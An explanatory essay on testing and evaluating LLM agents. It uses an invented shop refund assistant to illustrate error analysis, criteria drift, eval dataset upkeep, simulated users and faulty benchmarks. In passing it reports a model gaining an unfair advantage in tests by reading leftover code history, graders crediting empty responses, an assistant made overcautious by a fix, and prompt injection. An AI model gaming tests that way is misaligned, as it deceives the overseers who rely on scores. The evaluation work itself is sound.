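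*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 such relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on three language models, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of tests reported a failure. The researchers checked 937 of these failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real. False alarms can occur when a supposedly harmless change alters the meaning of a sentence, so that the answer should change too. The models, which included GPT-4, are now old, so the 18% is a poor guide to current ones, but the false alarms came mostly from the method and are likely to persist.

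*The ML Test Score* (2017) addressed the wider problem of how to tell whether a machine-learning system is ready for live use. Breck, Cai and colleagues, all at Google, observed that a model's behaviour is "difficult to specify a priori". They drew on experience with live systems to list 28 tests and monitoring needs, covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A company that rents its model can't inspect the training data, so it can't carry out some of the tests, but the advice to treat monitoring as part of testing still applies. In *How did the idea of Giskard emerge?*, Combessie (2021) names the list as an inspiration for Giskard, one of the three testing tools that Dobslaw and colleagues later examined.

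CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought behavioural testing from software engineering to language models. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks a simple case, such as a request to refund the £140 coffee machine, which the assistant should pass to staff. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the result, such as the customer's name. A directional expectation test changes something that should affect the result in a known way. If the price drops to £80, for example, the assistant should issue the refund itself. The last two types are metamorphic relations under different names.

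In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. CheckList suits isolated language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a deployed product also needs tests of its whole process, including document retrieval and tool use. Engineers can keep CheckList's types of test and apply them to the trace and database as well as the text. Formal metamorphic testing seems less common. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents a tool for metamorphic testing, calls its use on language models "unexpectedly underexplored". Rabanser and colleagues used the same idea under a plainer name when they reworded requests to see whether the results changed.

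### Is this a new discipline?

In *AI Reliability Engineering*, Ewerlof makes a good case that much of the work is site reliability engineering, which applies software engineering to running live systems. Repeating a prompt until the agent reaches its goal is a form of retry, and a harness that limits what the model can do is a guardrail. Reliability engineers have long built dependable systems from undependable parts, and Ewerlof sees a language model as another such part. Ewerlof has an interest in this argument, having written a book on reliability and teaching workshops on service levels, but the examples are sound. Much of the work could also be called quality assurance, which is where regression tests and boundary checks come from.

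The view that this work is a new discipline has weaker support than its popularity suggests. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues call "agent engineering" an emerging discipline, but only in a closing remark. Huo and colleagues give a fuller argument. They list things that agent testing lacks, such as a way to measure whether testing is sufficient and standard tools that can test a whole trace, but those gaps may only mean that the field is young.

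An experienced site reliability engineer taking over the refund assistant would already know how to set an error budget, write alerts and undo a bad release. They might never have had to decide whether a polite, technically successful session was wrong, or check whether a grader's verdicts could be trusted. A quality assurance engineer would be more used to judging sessions in this way, and machine-learning researchers have long measured success rates on labelled examples. The job seems to be a new specialism that mostly combines existing skills, and calling it a separate discipline seems premature.

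Many developers of open-source agents seem to test them only as they would conventional software. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 137 of them, but evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests in only 78. Only eight had tests for attacks such as prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. The study recorded whether tests existed, not whether they worked, and open-source projects may differ from commercial products.

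## How do engineers find out how a product fails?

The shop's written refund policy can supply some test cases, but it doesn't cover customers who have to send the same photo twice. Engineers find problems like that through error analysis. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evals because it helps a team decide which evals to write. They revised their instructions in September 2026.

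### The procedure

The team starts with about 100 traces that cover different users and kinds of request. If the product has no customers yet, the team can run invented requests through it.

A reviewer, ideally the domain expert, then reads at least 30 of the traces without AI help and writes a free-form note on anything that looks wrong from the customer's side. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise against using AI for this pass because its early guesses can bias the reviewer, who may then miss problems that take product knowledge to spot. The reviewer leaves causes for later, since Husain and Shankar report in *AI Evals* that people write better notes and get through more traces that way. The notes should also include problems that aren't the model's fault, such as an assistant having no way to fetch a tracking link.

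The reviewer normally notes only the first thing that went wrong in each trace, because one mistake often causes others, and noting them all would count the same fault several times. For example, if the assistant opens the wrong order, it may then check the wrong delivery date, refuse the refund and annoy the customer.

Next, the reviewer groups similar notes into named failure modes and counts the traces in each. An AI agent can search the remaining traces for more examples, but the reviewer accepts or rejects every suggestion. The reviewer stops when more traces no longer reveal new failure modes or change existing ones. Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 traces before stopping.

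There is no theory behind the number 100. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025), a set of notes from Husain and Shankar's course, reports that Husain calls it just a "magic number" to get people started. The notes estimate that reading 100 traces takes about an hour, or 36 seconds each, which may be realistic for short chats but probably not for an agent that made thirty tool calls. They also advise defining each failure mode so that a trace either shows it or doesn't, because people find it easier to answer a yes-or-no question consistently than to give a score from 1 to 5.

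### Six notes on the refund assistant

Suppose the shop accepts refund requests up to 30 days after delivery. Here are six invented notes and the failure modes they form:

| Reviewer's note | Failure mode |
| --- | --- |
| Photo was in her first message. Asked for a photo anyway. | Asks for something the customer already gave |
| Gave the order number, then had to give it again after the lookup. | Asks for something the customer already gave |
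| Said it arrived broken. Asked why he's returning it. | Asks for something the customer already gave |
| Refused as "over 30 days". Parcel only came 12 days ago. | Counts the 30 days from the order date |
| Told her the last day is the 3rd. Should be the 9th. | Counts the 30 days from the order date |
| Wants a return label. Assistant has no way to send one. | Can't send a return label |

The reviewer continues until the count covers 100 traces from the past month. Sixty are chosen at random, and the other 40 are sessions where the customer complained or came back within a week.

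| First problem in the trace | 60 random traces | 40 complaints and returns | All 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for something the customer already gave | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Counts the 30 days from the order date | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Can't send a return label | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Other problems | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing wrong | 44 | 16 | 60 |

Only one of the 60 random traces contains the date error, which the team had planned to fix first because it caused the most complaints. Nine contain a repeated question. The reviewer rereads those nine and finds that four of the customers left without the refund they were owed. The team therefore starts with the repeated questions. The product manager takes on the return labels, which need a new feature.

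Teams shouldn't decide what to fix first by frequency alone. If even one trace had shown a refund going to a stranger, the team should have fixed that first. The count also gives only a rough estimate. Nine out of 60 is 15%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 26%.

### Where the method comes from

Husain and Shankar call the note-writing "open coding" and the grouping "axial coding". In qualitative research, a code is a short label that a researcher attaches to part of an interview or field note. Both terms come from grounded theory, an approach that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. Researchers who use it build categories from their material instead of starting with a hypothesis.

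According to *Applying qualitative methods to experimental designs* (Leplaa, Tönjes and colleagues, 2025), observers with a checklist of fixed categories work quickly and tend to agree with each other, but the checklist determines in advance what they record. Free notes capture more of the situation, but observers who write them agree less. Error analysis starts with free notes and ends with something close to a checklist.

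Axial coding originally meant more than grouping similar notes. *A study on the influencing factors of older adults dining satisfaction* applies a version by Juliet Corbin and Strauss to canteens for older people. In that version, researchers also relate each category to the conditions that produce it, its context, how people respond and what follows. For the repeated questions, the reviewer might record that they happen mostly when the photo arrives before the order number, and that many customers then leave. This takes longer but would help the engineer find the cause sooner.

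The stopping rule also comes from grounded theory, where it is called theoretical saturation. According to *Theoretical Sampling, Saturation, and Grounded Theory*, Glaser and Strauss used saturation to decide sample size and did not require the sample to be representative. A team that stops at saturation may therefore have a good list of failure modes without knowing how common each one is.

The list will also lack some rare failures. If a failure affects a share *q* of sessions, the chance that *n* random traces include at least one example is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 100 traces, that chance is about 95% for a failure that affects 3% of sessions, but 63% for one that affects 1%. At 12,000 requests every four weeks, a 1% failure would affect 120 customers in that time.

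In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed sessions in which several agents debated a question, and measured how many sessions it takes to find the different kinds of failure. A sample of 50 sessions revealed all the broad categories but only 80.8% of the detailed ones. A sample of 200 revealed 91.9% of the detailed categories, and a sample of 500 revealed 95.4%. Because all of these sessions had failed, a team reading a mixture of good and bad sessions would probably need a larger sample.

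### Which traces to read

| Way of choosing | Example for the refund assistant | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw | 60 sessions from last month | Rare failures |
| Clusters of similar sessions | A few each on gift cards, late parcels and broken items | Differences that the clustering ignores |
| Outliers | The longest sessions, or those with the most tool calls | Failures in sessions of ordinary length |
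| Flags from an existing grader | Sessions that an AI judge marked as rude | Problems that no grader looks for |
| Complaints | Chats with a thumbs-down | Problems that customers don't notice or report |
| Customers who came back | A second message about the same order within seven days | Customers who gave up |

Husain and Shankar suggest that new teams rely mostly on broad sampling methods, such as random draws and clusters. Teams can use more targeted methods as they learn where failures occur, but should keep some random traces in every batch. For the refund assistant, conversations with returning customers are especially useful because the first sign of a false promise may be a customer asking a week later where the money is.

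Unusual length can be a misleading sign of failure. Coding agents' failed runs tend to be longer than their successful ones, but *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção in which the relationship reversed after they controlled for task difficulty. Hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. An engineer who sorts the refund assistant's sessions by length may therefore find mostly complicated requests, some of which the assistant handled well.

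Engineers can also learn from sessions that ended well. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of the 500 successful debates they examined. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones, so someone who read only the failed debates could easily have blamed those errors for the result. But agents kept to a wrong interpretation after a correction in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones.

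This is also a reason not to always stop at the first problem. A reviewer who does won't record that the agent later missed a chance to correct it. Husain and Shankar allow reviewers to note every independent failure where practical, and the extra effort seems worthwhile for agents that work through many steps.

### Why complaints can't give a failure rate

Suppose the shop handles 12,000 requests in four weeks and receives 60 complaints about the assistant, 30 of which turn out to concern wrong refund decisions. To estimate the total number of wrong decisions, the engineer needs to divide 30 by the share of affected customers who complain, but the engineer can't tell that share from the complaints. If half of them complain, there were 60 wrong decisions, a rate of 0.5%. If one in twenty complains, there were 600, a rate of 5%.

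The engineer also can't assume that the same share of customers will complain about every failure. Three of the eleven customers with gift-card orders had complained about their missing refunds, but customers who receive too much money will hardly ever complain. These differences also distort the ranking of failures. In the invented count, the date error was the most common problem among complaints and returns, though it was rare in the random sample. Even the trend in complaints can be misleading, because a new "report a problem" button might double their number while the assistant stays the same.

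Complaints are still a quick way to collect examples of a known problem, but the engineer should use only the random traces to estimate how often it happens.

### Criteria drift

As they read, reviewers often change their minds about what counts as a failure. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Shankar, who led the study, also co-wrote the instructions for error analysis.

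The study recruited nine practitioners through a Twitter post, all with experience building products on language models. They worked with a prompt that told GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria for a good answer and wrote graders to apply them. Participants marked answers as good or bad, and the tool used their marks to choose between graders. Each participant had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while working.

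Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass answers in which most entities were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. Another regretted choosing criteria before marking any answers and told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

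Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fix all the criteria for judging outputs before seeing the outputs, and they doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. The study was too small and short to show whether more time would have helped. They acknowledge that participants had little time for repeated rounds and that the study did not cover products in live use.

Later work supports the basic finding. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed them, and found disagreements with an AI judge when they compared its scores with a chatbot's answers. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested the idea with five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had used such services, and five language models.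 Each wrote criteria after reading a request and again after reading three answers to it. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording before they saw the answers, but an average of 4.2 after. One dietitian wrote a criterion banning paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them.

However, all the groups began to ask for things the answers already contained, such as bulleted lists. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether some of the change is overfitting, meaning that reviewers come to want whatever the product does. The two practitioners who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have done the same. Neither study had a comparison group that reconsidered its criteria without seeing answers, so some of the change may also be due to extra thinking time.

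Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed rubric before reading because reviewers may overlook whatever it leaves out. Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write detailed criteria first, because the experts' criteria drew most on professional knowledge at that stage. The shop can combine the two approaches by treating the refund policy as fixed and letting its views on tone, length and unnecessary questions develop during reading. If the policy isn't fixed, a reviewer who has seen forty wrongly refused refunds might start to find them normal.

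The shop can also measure drift in a reviewer's standards. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had participants rate the same control ideas on two occasions, then subtracted each person's change on those ideas from their later ratings of AI-generated ones. A reviewer could mark the same fifteen old traces every few months. If the reviewer fails more of those traces than before, part of any apparent decline in the assistant comes from stricter marking.

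### One reviewer or several

Giving one expert the final say keeps the failure modes consistent, but that expert may miss the same kind of problem every time. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, the experts asked for precise content, such as limits on added sugar, while the people who used the services cared more about layout, plain language and cost. A payments specialist might well approve a response that handles a refund correctly but explains it in a way customers can't follow.

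Reviewers can disagree with one another. Pitre and colleagues had three people use a shared list of labels to categorize each of 200 failed traces. On average, the labels they agreed on made up 82% of all the labels they assigned for broad categories, and 73% for detailed ones. In Shankar and colleagues' study, every participant had a rule against hashtags, but they interpreted it differently. One didn't want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol.

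For the shop, one expert could reasonably read every trace while a member of the support team independently reads twenty of them. If they disagree about whether the assistant should have refunded a lamp, the policy may be unclear, and the product manager should decide. Research teams often go further. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), annotators read coding agents' traces, assigned failure modes and marked the step where the decisive failure emerged, and the researchers measured agreement on both.

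### What published lists of failures add

Researchers have published many taxonomies, or organised lists, of the ways agents fail. One of the best known is MAST, from 2025. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes MAST as having 14 failure modes in three groups and a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven systems for building teams of agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to another system's traces and found repeated steps (15.7%) more often than failures to ask for clarification (6.8%).

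Reviewers can use a published list of failures to find problems they haven't thought of. If the list includes failure to ask for clarification, for example, they have good reason to look again at sessions where a customer has two kettle orders. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), which draws on 900 traces, describes models replacing something they can't find with a plausible alternative. The refund assistant would be making this mistake if its lookup missed last month's kettle and it refunded the one from the spring.

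General lists of failures are less helpful with the details. The assistant's repeated questions would fit MAST's "loss of conversation history" fairly well. The date error would probably count as disobeying the task specification, but that category doesn't show that the assistant is counting from the wrong day. The missing return label fits no obvious category, since the model did nothing wrong.

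Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*. Cemri also worked on MAST, but the newer method has language models build a taxonomy from a product's own traces. Across six domains, any two of these taxonomies shared on average only 14% of their combined entries, or 50% when the researchers compared broad families of failure. A panel of language models also labelled 117 traces that four software engineers had already annotated. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the panel's agreement with the engineers was 0.68 using the tailored taxonomy and 0.52 using an existing handmade one.

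The practical advantage over MAST was smaller. On 50 programming tasks, a coding agent solved 25 without any prompt to review its own work, 30 when it wrote free-form criticism of itself, 34 when it checked itself against MAST, and 35 when it used a tailored taxonomy. A difference of one task in a single run could easily be chance, so this test gives little reason to think the tailored taxonomy was better than MAST for self-review.

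For the refund assistant, a published list is probably best used after the reviewer has written their own notes. Reading it earlier could bias them in the same way as an AI's suggestions. Afterwards, they can check the list for entries their notes don't cover.

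## How is an evaluation dataset built and kept current?

An evaluation dataset is a maintained collection of test cases. One of the shop's cases might come from the date error, in which the assistant counts the 30-day refund window from the order date instead of the delivery date.

### One complete test case

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Customer's aim | She wants her money back for a toaster that arrived cracked, not a replacement. She has a photo and knows the order number, but gives each only when asked. |
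| First message | "hi my toaster came cracked, can i get a refund" |
| Starting database | The date is 20 June. Customer 6130 has one order, number 7741, for a £38 toaster. She ordered it on 11 May, paid by bank card and received it on 8 June. The refunds table is empty. |
| Policy | Customers can ask for a refund up to 30 days after delivery. Damage claims need a photo. The customer must confirm the order and amount. |
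| Required outcome | One refund record, for £38 against order 7741, and a message that tells her the amount |
| Forbidden actions | Refunding before the identity check, the photo or her confirmation; changing any other record; passing the case to staff |
| Reference solution | Verify her identity, look up the order, ask for the photo, ask her to confirm the £38, issue the refund, tell her |

The customer's aim is separate from her first message because the assistant will ask questions, and whoever plays the customer needs to know how to answer them. The database sets the date to 20 June because the correct answer depends on it. By that date, the toaster had arrived 12 days earlier but the order was 40 days old, so an assistant that counts from the order date will refuse. If the test used the real date, the correct answer would change on 9 July.

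The test software makes a fresh copy of the starting database before every run. Otherwise, the second run would begin with an order that the first had already refunded. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks in its internal tests by reading the code history left over from earlier attempts.

The required outcome describes only the result, so the assistant can ask for the photo before or after it looks up the order. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. If a step matters in itself, as the identity check does, skipping it can be listed as a forbidden action.

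The reference solution shows that the case is solvable. The engineer runs this solution through the graders before testing the assistant, and if it fails, either the case or a grader is wrong. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a case every time over many attempts, the case is more likely to be broken than too hard.

Anthropic considers a case good if two domain experts would independently agree on whether a result passes and could complete the task themselves. Suppose the toaster customer had two bank cards on file and asked for the refund "on my card". One expert might accept a refund to the card she paid with, while the other might want the assistant to ask which card she meant. The shop should settle this in its policy before using the case. The customer's message can stay vague, as real messages often are, if the experts agree on how the assistant should handle it.

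### Where the cases come from

Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures a great start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small set can detect. It suggests beginning with whatever the team already checks by hand before a release, then going through the bug tracker and support queue, prioritizing the failures that hurt users most. Husain and Shankar also want a case for every important workflow, and find that these sets often grow to 100 or more cases. Experts can add situations that haven't come up yet, such as a refund to a card that has since expired.

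A case from a live session contains a real person's details, which the engineer has to remove without removing the failure. If they replaced the toaster customer's dates at random, the parcel might no longer be late enough to expose the date error. Moving every date by the same number of days hides the real dates and keeps the gaps between them. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar warn that redaction software can miss sensitive information, so someone should check its output. Where possible, they prefer to use sessions that customers have agreed to share.

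They treat synthetic data as a last resort for that problem, but recommend it for products with no customers yet and for known failures that rarely occur. Simply asking a language model for test questions tends to produce generic, repetitive ones. Their method starts by listing how requests differ. For refunds, the differences might be the reason (broken, late, wrong item, changed mind), the payment (bank card, gift card, both), the style of writing (brief, angry, rambling) and the price (under or over £100). That gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The engineer writes about 20 by hand, has a model produce the others, and discards any that make no sense. A separate prompt then turns each combination into a message. "Wrong item, gift card, brief, under £100" might become "got a blender not a mixer, paid w voucher, refund?"

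Synthetic cases can't show how often a failure happens. Husain and Shankar also distrust them for specialist documents, high-stakes fields, and languages or dialects with little written material. For requests in Welsh, the shop would do better to ask a Welsh speaker.

A team needs examples of bad answers to check its graders, but invented ones can be unrealistic. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, finds that strong models asked to write bad answers make the errors too exaggerated or too subtle. Yan gets more natural failures by giving the ordinary task to a weaker model.

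### Simulated customers

The engineer can script the toaster customer's first message but not the rest of the conversation, because the assistant might ask for the photo, the order number and her reasons in any sequence. Teams often have a second language model play the customer. This model receives the customer's aim and the facts she knows, and the test software passes messages between it and the assistant until the conversation ends. τ-bench, a public set of airline and retail tasks from the customer-service company Sierra, works this way.

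Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how well simulated customers stand in for people. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with the same agent and 31 language models playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of sessions with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of sessions.

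Simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. They tended to give all the details at once and used less accusatory language. For GPT-4o, an older model, 49% of messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic customers.

Simulation can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. They were the poorest substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points,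 so the shop's engineer should use the same model to play the customer when comparing two versions of the assistant.

Telling the simulated customer to be terse and impatient may not fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. At the shop, support staff could play the customer in twenty cases before a large release. This check would be imperfect, since people playing a role may be more patient than customers who want their own money back.

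### Testing when the assistant should not act

If every test case about approval involved a refund that needs approval, an assistant that referred every refund to staff would get full marks. Anthropic faced this problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude chat product. It wanted the model to search for things like the weather but to answer questions like "who founded Apple?" without searching. The team wrote cases of both kinds and still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to find the right balance.

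The shop needs cases on both sides of each behaviour, and they are most informative when they differ in only one or two details:

| Behaviour | Case where it should happen | Case where it should not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing the refund to staff | Broken coffee machine, £140 | Broken coffee machine, £80 |
| Asking for a photo | Cracked kettle, no photo yet | Cracked kettle, photo in the first message |
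| Refusing because it's too late | Parcel arrived 31 days ago | Order is 40 days old, parcel arrived 12 days ago |
| Asking which order | Two kettle orders | One kettle order |

The gift-card fix at first made the assistant too cautious, and the engineer noticed only because the dataset included ordinary card refunds.

Cases that should end without a refund need a check on the assistant's message as well as the database, because an assistant that does nothing also leaves the refunds table empty. The public test set τ-bench had a fault of this kind and counted empty responses as successful, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post about another public test set.

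### Capability sets and regression sets

Anthropic separates difficult tasks from those the product already handles. The difficult tasks form a capability set, where scores should start low and leave room to improve. The others form a regression set, where scores should stay close to 100% and any drop suggests that something has broken.

Suppose the shop's 240 cases consist of 200 regression cases and 40 capability cases about orders with several items. In March the assistant passes all 200 regression cases and 12 capability cases, for a total of 212 out of 240, or 88%. In April it passes 192 regression cases and 20 capability cases, which is also 212. A single score would show no change, although eight regression cases that passed in March now fail.

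Once the assistant handles a capability case reliably, the engineer moves it to the regression set, which Anthropic calls graduating. The shop might first require ten passes out of ten on two successive versions. The case originally tested whether the assistant could handle such an order, and now tests whether it still does so every time. Tests for fixed bugs, such as the gift-card test, can go straight into the regression set.

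Husain and Shankar warn that a team passing 100% of its evals probably isn't challenging its product enough, and suggest that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful. This is good advice for a capability set, but in the shop's regression set a 70% pass rate would mean that 60 known jobs had stopped working.

Husain and Shankar disagree more directly with Anthropic about when to write the cases. Anthropic recommends writing them before the feature works. It builds some features that will work only if models improve over the next few months, and running the capability set on each new model quickly shows which of them now work. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this because a team can't foresee how a language model will fail, and may spend its time on errors that never happen. They make an exception for specific constraints where success is easy to define. The shop could write a case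 for the planned return labels in advance, to check that the label matches the order, and wait for real traces before writing the rest.

A capability set becomes less informative as scores approach the maximum. Anthropic says that Qodo, a start-up that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short, single-attempt coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built new tests.

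### How a dataset goes out of date

If the shop cut its refund window from 30 days to 14, the correct answer in the toaster case would stay the same, because the parcel arrived 12 days ago. But in a similar case where the parcel arrived 20 days ago, the assistant would now pass by breaking the policy. The engineer can find such cases quickly if each one is tagged with the rules it depends on. Customers' needs change too. When the shop starts selling furniture, a dataset of cases about kettles won't include a customer who needs a sofa collected.

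An unchanged test case can stop working properly when its environment changes. In May 2026, an update to Terminal-Bench (2026), a public set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine had relied on outside software or data that had since changed. Eight allowed too little computing power or time for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, including one that asked for a query in one database language and checked for another.

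Test cases can also leak into the assistant's instructions. An engineer who wants the assistant to handle late parcels might paste the toaster conversation into the instructions as an example. The assistant would then pass the toaster case by following the example, even if it still refused a customer whose lamp was late. The simplest protection is to keep the examples separate from the test cases. Repeatedly changing the instructions to pass particular cases has a milder form of the same effect, because each change makes the score a less reliable measure of how the assistant will handle new customers. The shop could set aside some cases, keep them from whoever writes the instructions, and run them only before a release.

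The answers to public test sets can also end up in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the set. The shop's cases are private, so leaks through its own prompts are probably a greater risk than leaks into training data.

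### When the test is wrong

Errors in test cases are common even in widely used datasets. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited τ-bench and corrected many of its answers. In one airline task, the policy allowed compensation for a delay only after the customer changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the answer key still required a $150 certificate, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. *SABER* also found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks gave the simulated customer too little detail, for example by mentioning "the credit card" when there were two on file.

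Rabanser and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as containing errors and used only the other 26 in their reliability study. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some of the excluded tasks were impossible because they referred to dates in the past. Rabanser and colleagues point out that errors in the answer key also distort measures of confidence, because an agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when that answer is marked wrong.

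The errors changed which model scored highest. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 scored 45.3%, behind Claude Sonnet 4 at 51.3% and a Qwen model at 49.3%. After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers and clarified the instructions, GPT-5 led with 78.9%, followed by Claude at 72.1% and Qwen at 58.5%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but a company choosing a model from the original scores could easily have picked the wrong one. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* has since incorporated many corrections from this audit and others.

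Faulty tests don't always change how systems rank. Repairing Terminal-Bench raised scores by up to 12 percentage points, but Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. A team that only wants to know which version is better may therefore be able to tolerate some bad cases, but a shop that wants to claim 98% of refunds are correct can't, because the errors distort the percentage.

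Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, rose from 42% to 95%. Most of the rise came from changing the harness, though people sometimes cite it as an example of bad grading. Replacing the benchmark's standard harness with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score to 78%. The last 17 points came after the maintainers reviewed eight of the model's answers that the grader had marked wrong, accepted all eight, and removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online. One of the grading faults Anthropic describes was rejecting "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…".

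The effect of the harness depended on the model. Opus 4.1, an earlier model, scored almost ten points higher with the standard harness than with Claude Code. The shop should therefore test its assistant in the harness customers use, and shouldn't assume that a harness that suits one model will suit the next.

The CORE-Bench maintainers say many of the benchmark's grading errors became visible only once agents were good enough to run into them. When they built it, the best agent scored about 20%, and few agents got far enough to solve a task in an unexpected way. The cases that a strong product still fails are therefore a good place to look for mistakes in the tests.

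Expert review before release doesn't catch every faulty problem. Three experts had independently checked each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI later audited 138 that one of its models didn't solve consistently, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to be faulty, so the share for the whole set is probably lower. It then recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that set's 731 tasks are broken.

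In the second audit, software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The engineers were more likely to notice tests that let incomplete work pass. They reported this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An engineer who rechecks only failed cases will miss this fault, and every correction will raise the score, so the team should also recheck some of the cases that passed.

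### A maintenance routine for the shop

Anthropic says a test set needs a clear owner. At the shop, this would be the reliability engineer, with the payments expert approving any change to a correct answer. The routine might look like this:

| When | What the owner does |
| --- | --- |
| After a confirmed failure | Adds a case for it, and one where the assistant should do the opposite |
| Before a policy change | Finds every case with that rule's tag and corrects the answer |
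| After a full run | Reads the traces of all new failures and a few passes |
| Every month | Moves dependable capability cases to the regression set and adds harder ones from recent traces |
| Every quarter | Reruns the reference solutions and has a second expert judge twenty cases without seeing the answers |

The dataset also needs a version history, with a reason for each change. Suppose the assistant scored 91% in May on version 6 of the dataset, and a new release scores 94% in June on version 7. The difference might come from the assistant or from the cases, and running the May assistant on version 7 would show which. Husain and Shankar suggest also tracking product measures over longer periods, such as how many customers leave. For the assistant, a useful measure would be the share of customers who write again about the same refund.

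The engineer should eventually retire some cases, such as those based on a policy that no longer exists or those that test the same thing as another case. If a test always passes, Husain and Shankar would also run it less often or drop it, starting with expensive tests that need an AI judge. The decision should depend on both the cost of the test and the harm a failure could cause. A database check that no refund has gone to a stranger costs almost nothing, so the shop should keep it even after two years without a failure.

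## How are answers graded, and when can an AI judge be trusted?

Suppose the assistant has handled the request about the cracked toaster. It refunded £38 against the right order, but it asked for the order number twice and ended with "All done! The money will be in your account tomorrow," although the shop's card refunds take up to five working days. Code, an AI judge and a person can all grade this session, but each suits different questions.

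| Question about the session | Suitable grader | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there exactly one new refund, for £38 against order 7741? | Code | Yes |
| Did an identity check succeed before the refund? | Code | Yes |
| Did the assistant ask for something the customer had already given? | AI judge | Yes |
| Does the last message promise anything the policy doesn't? | AI judge | Yes |
| Does the photo show damage the shop should pay for? | Support expert | Yes |
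| Is a wrong arrival date serious enough to fail the session? | Support expert | Yes |

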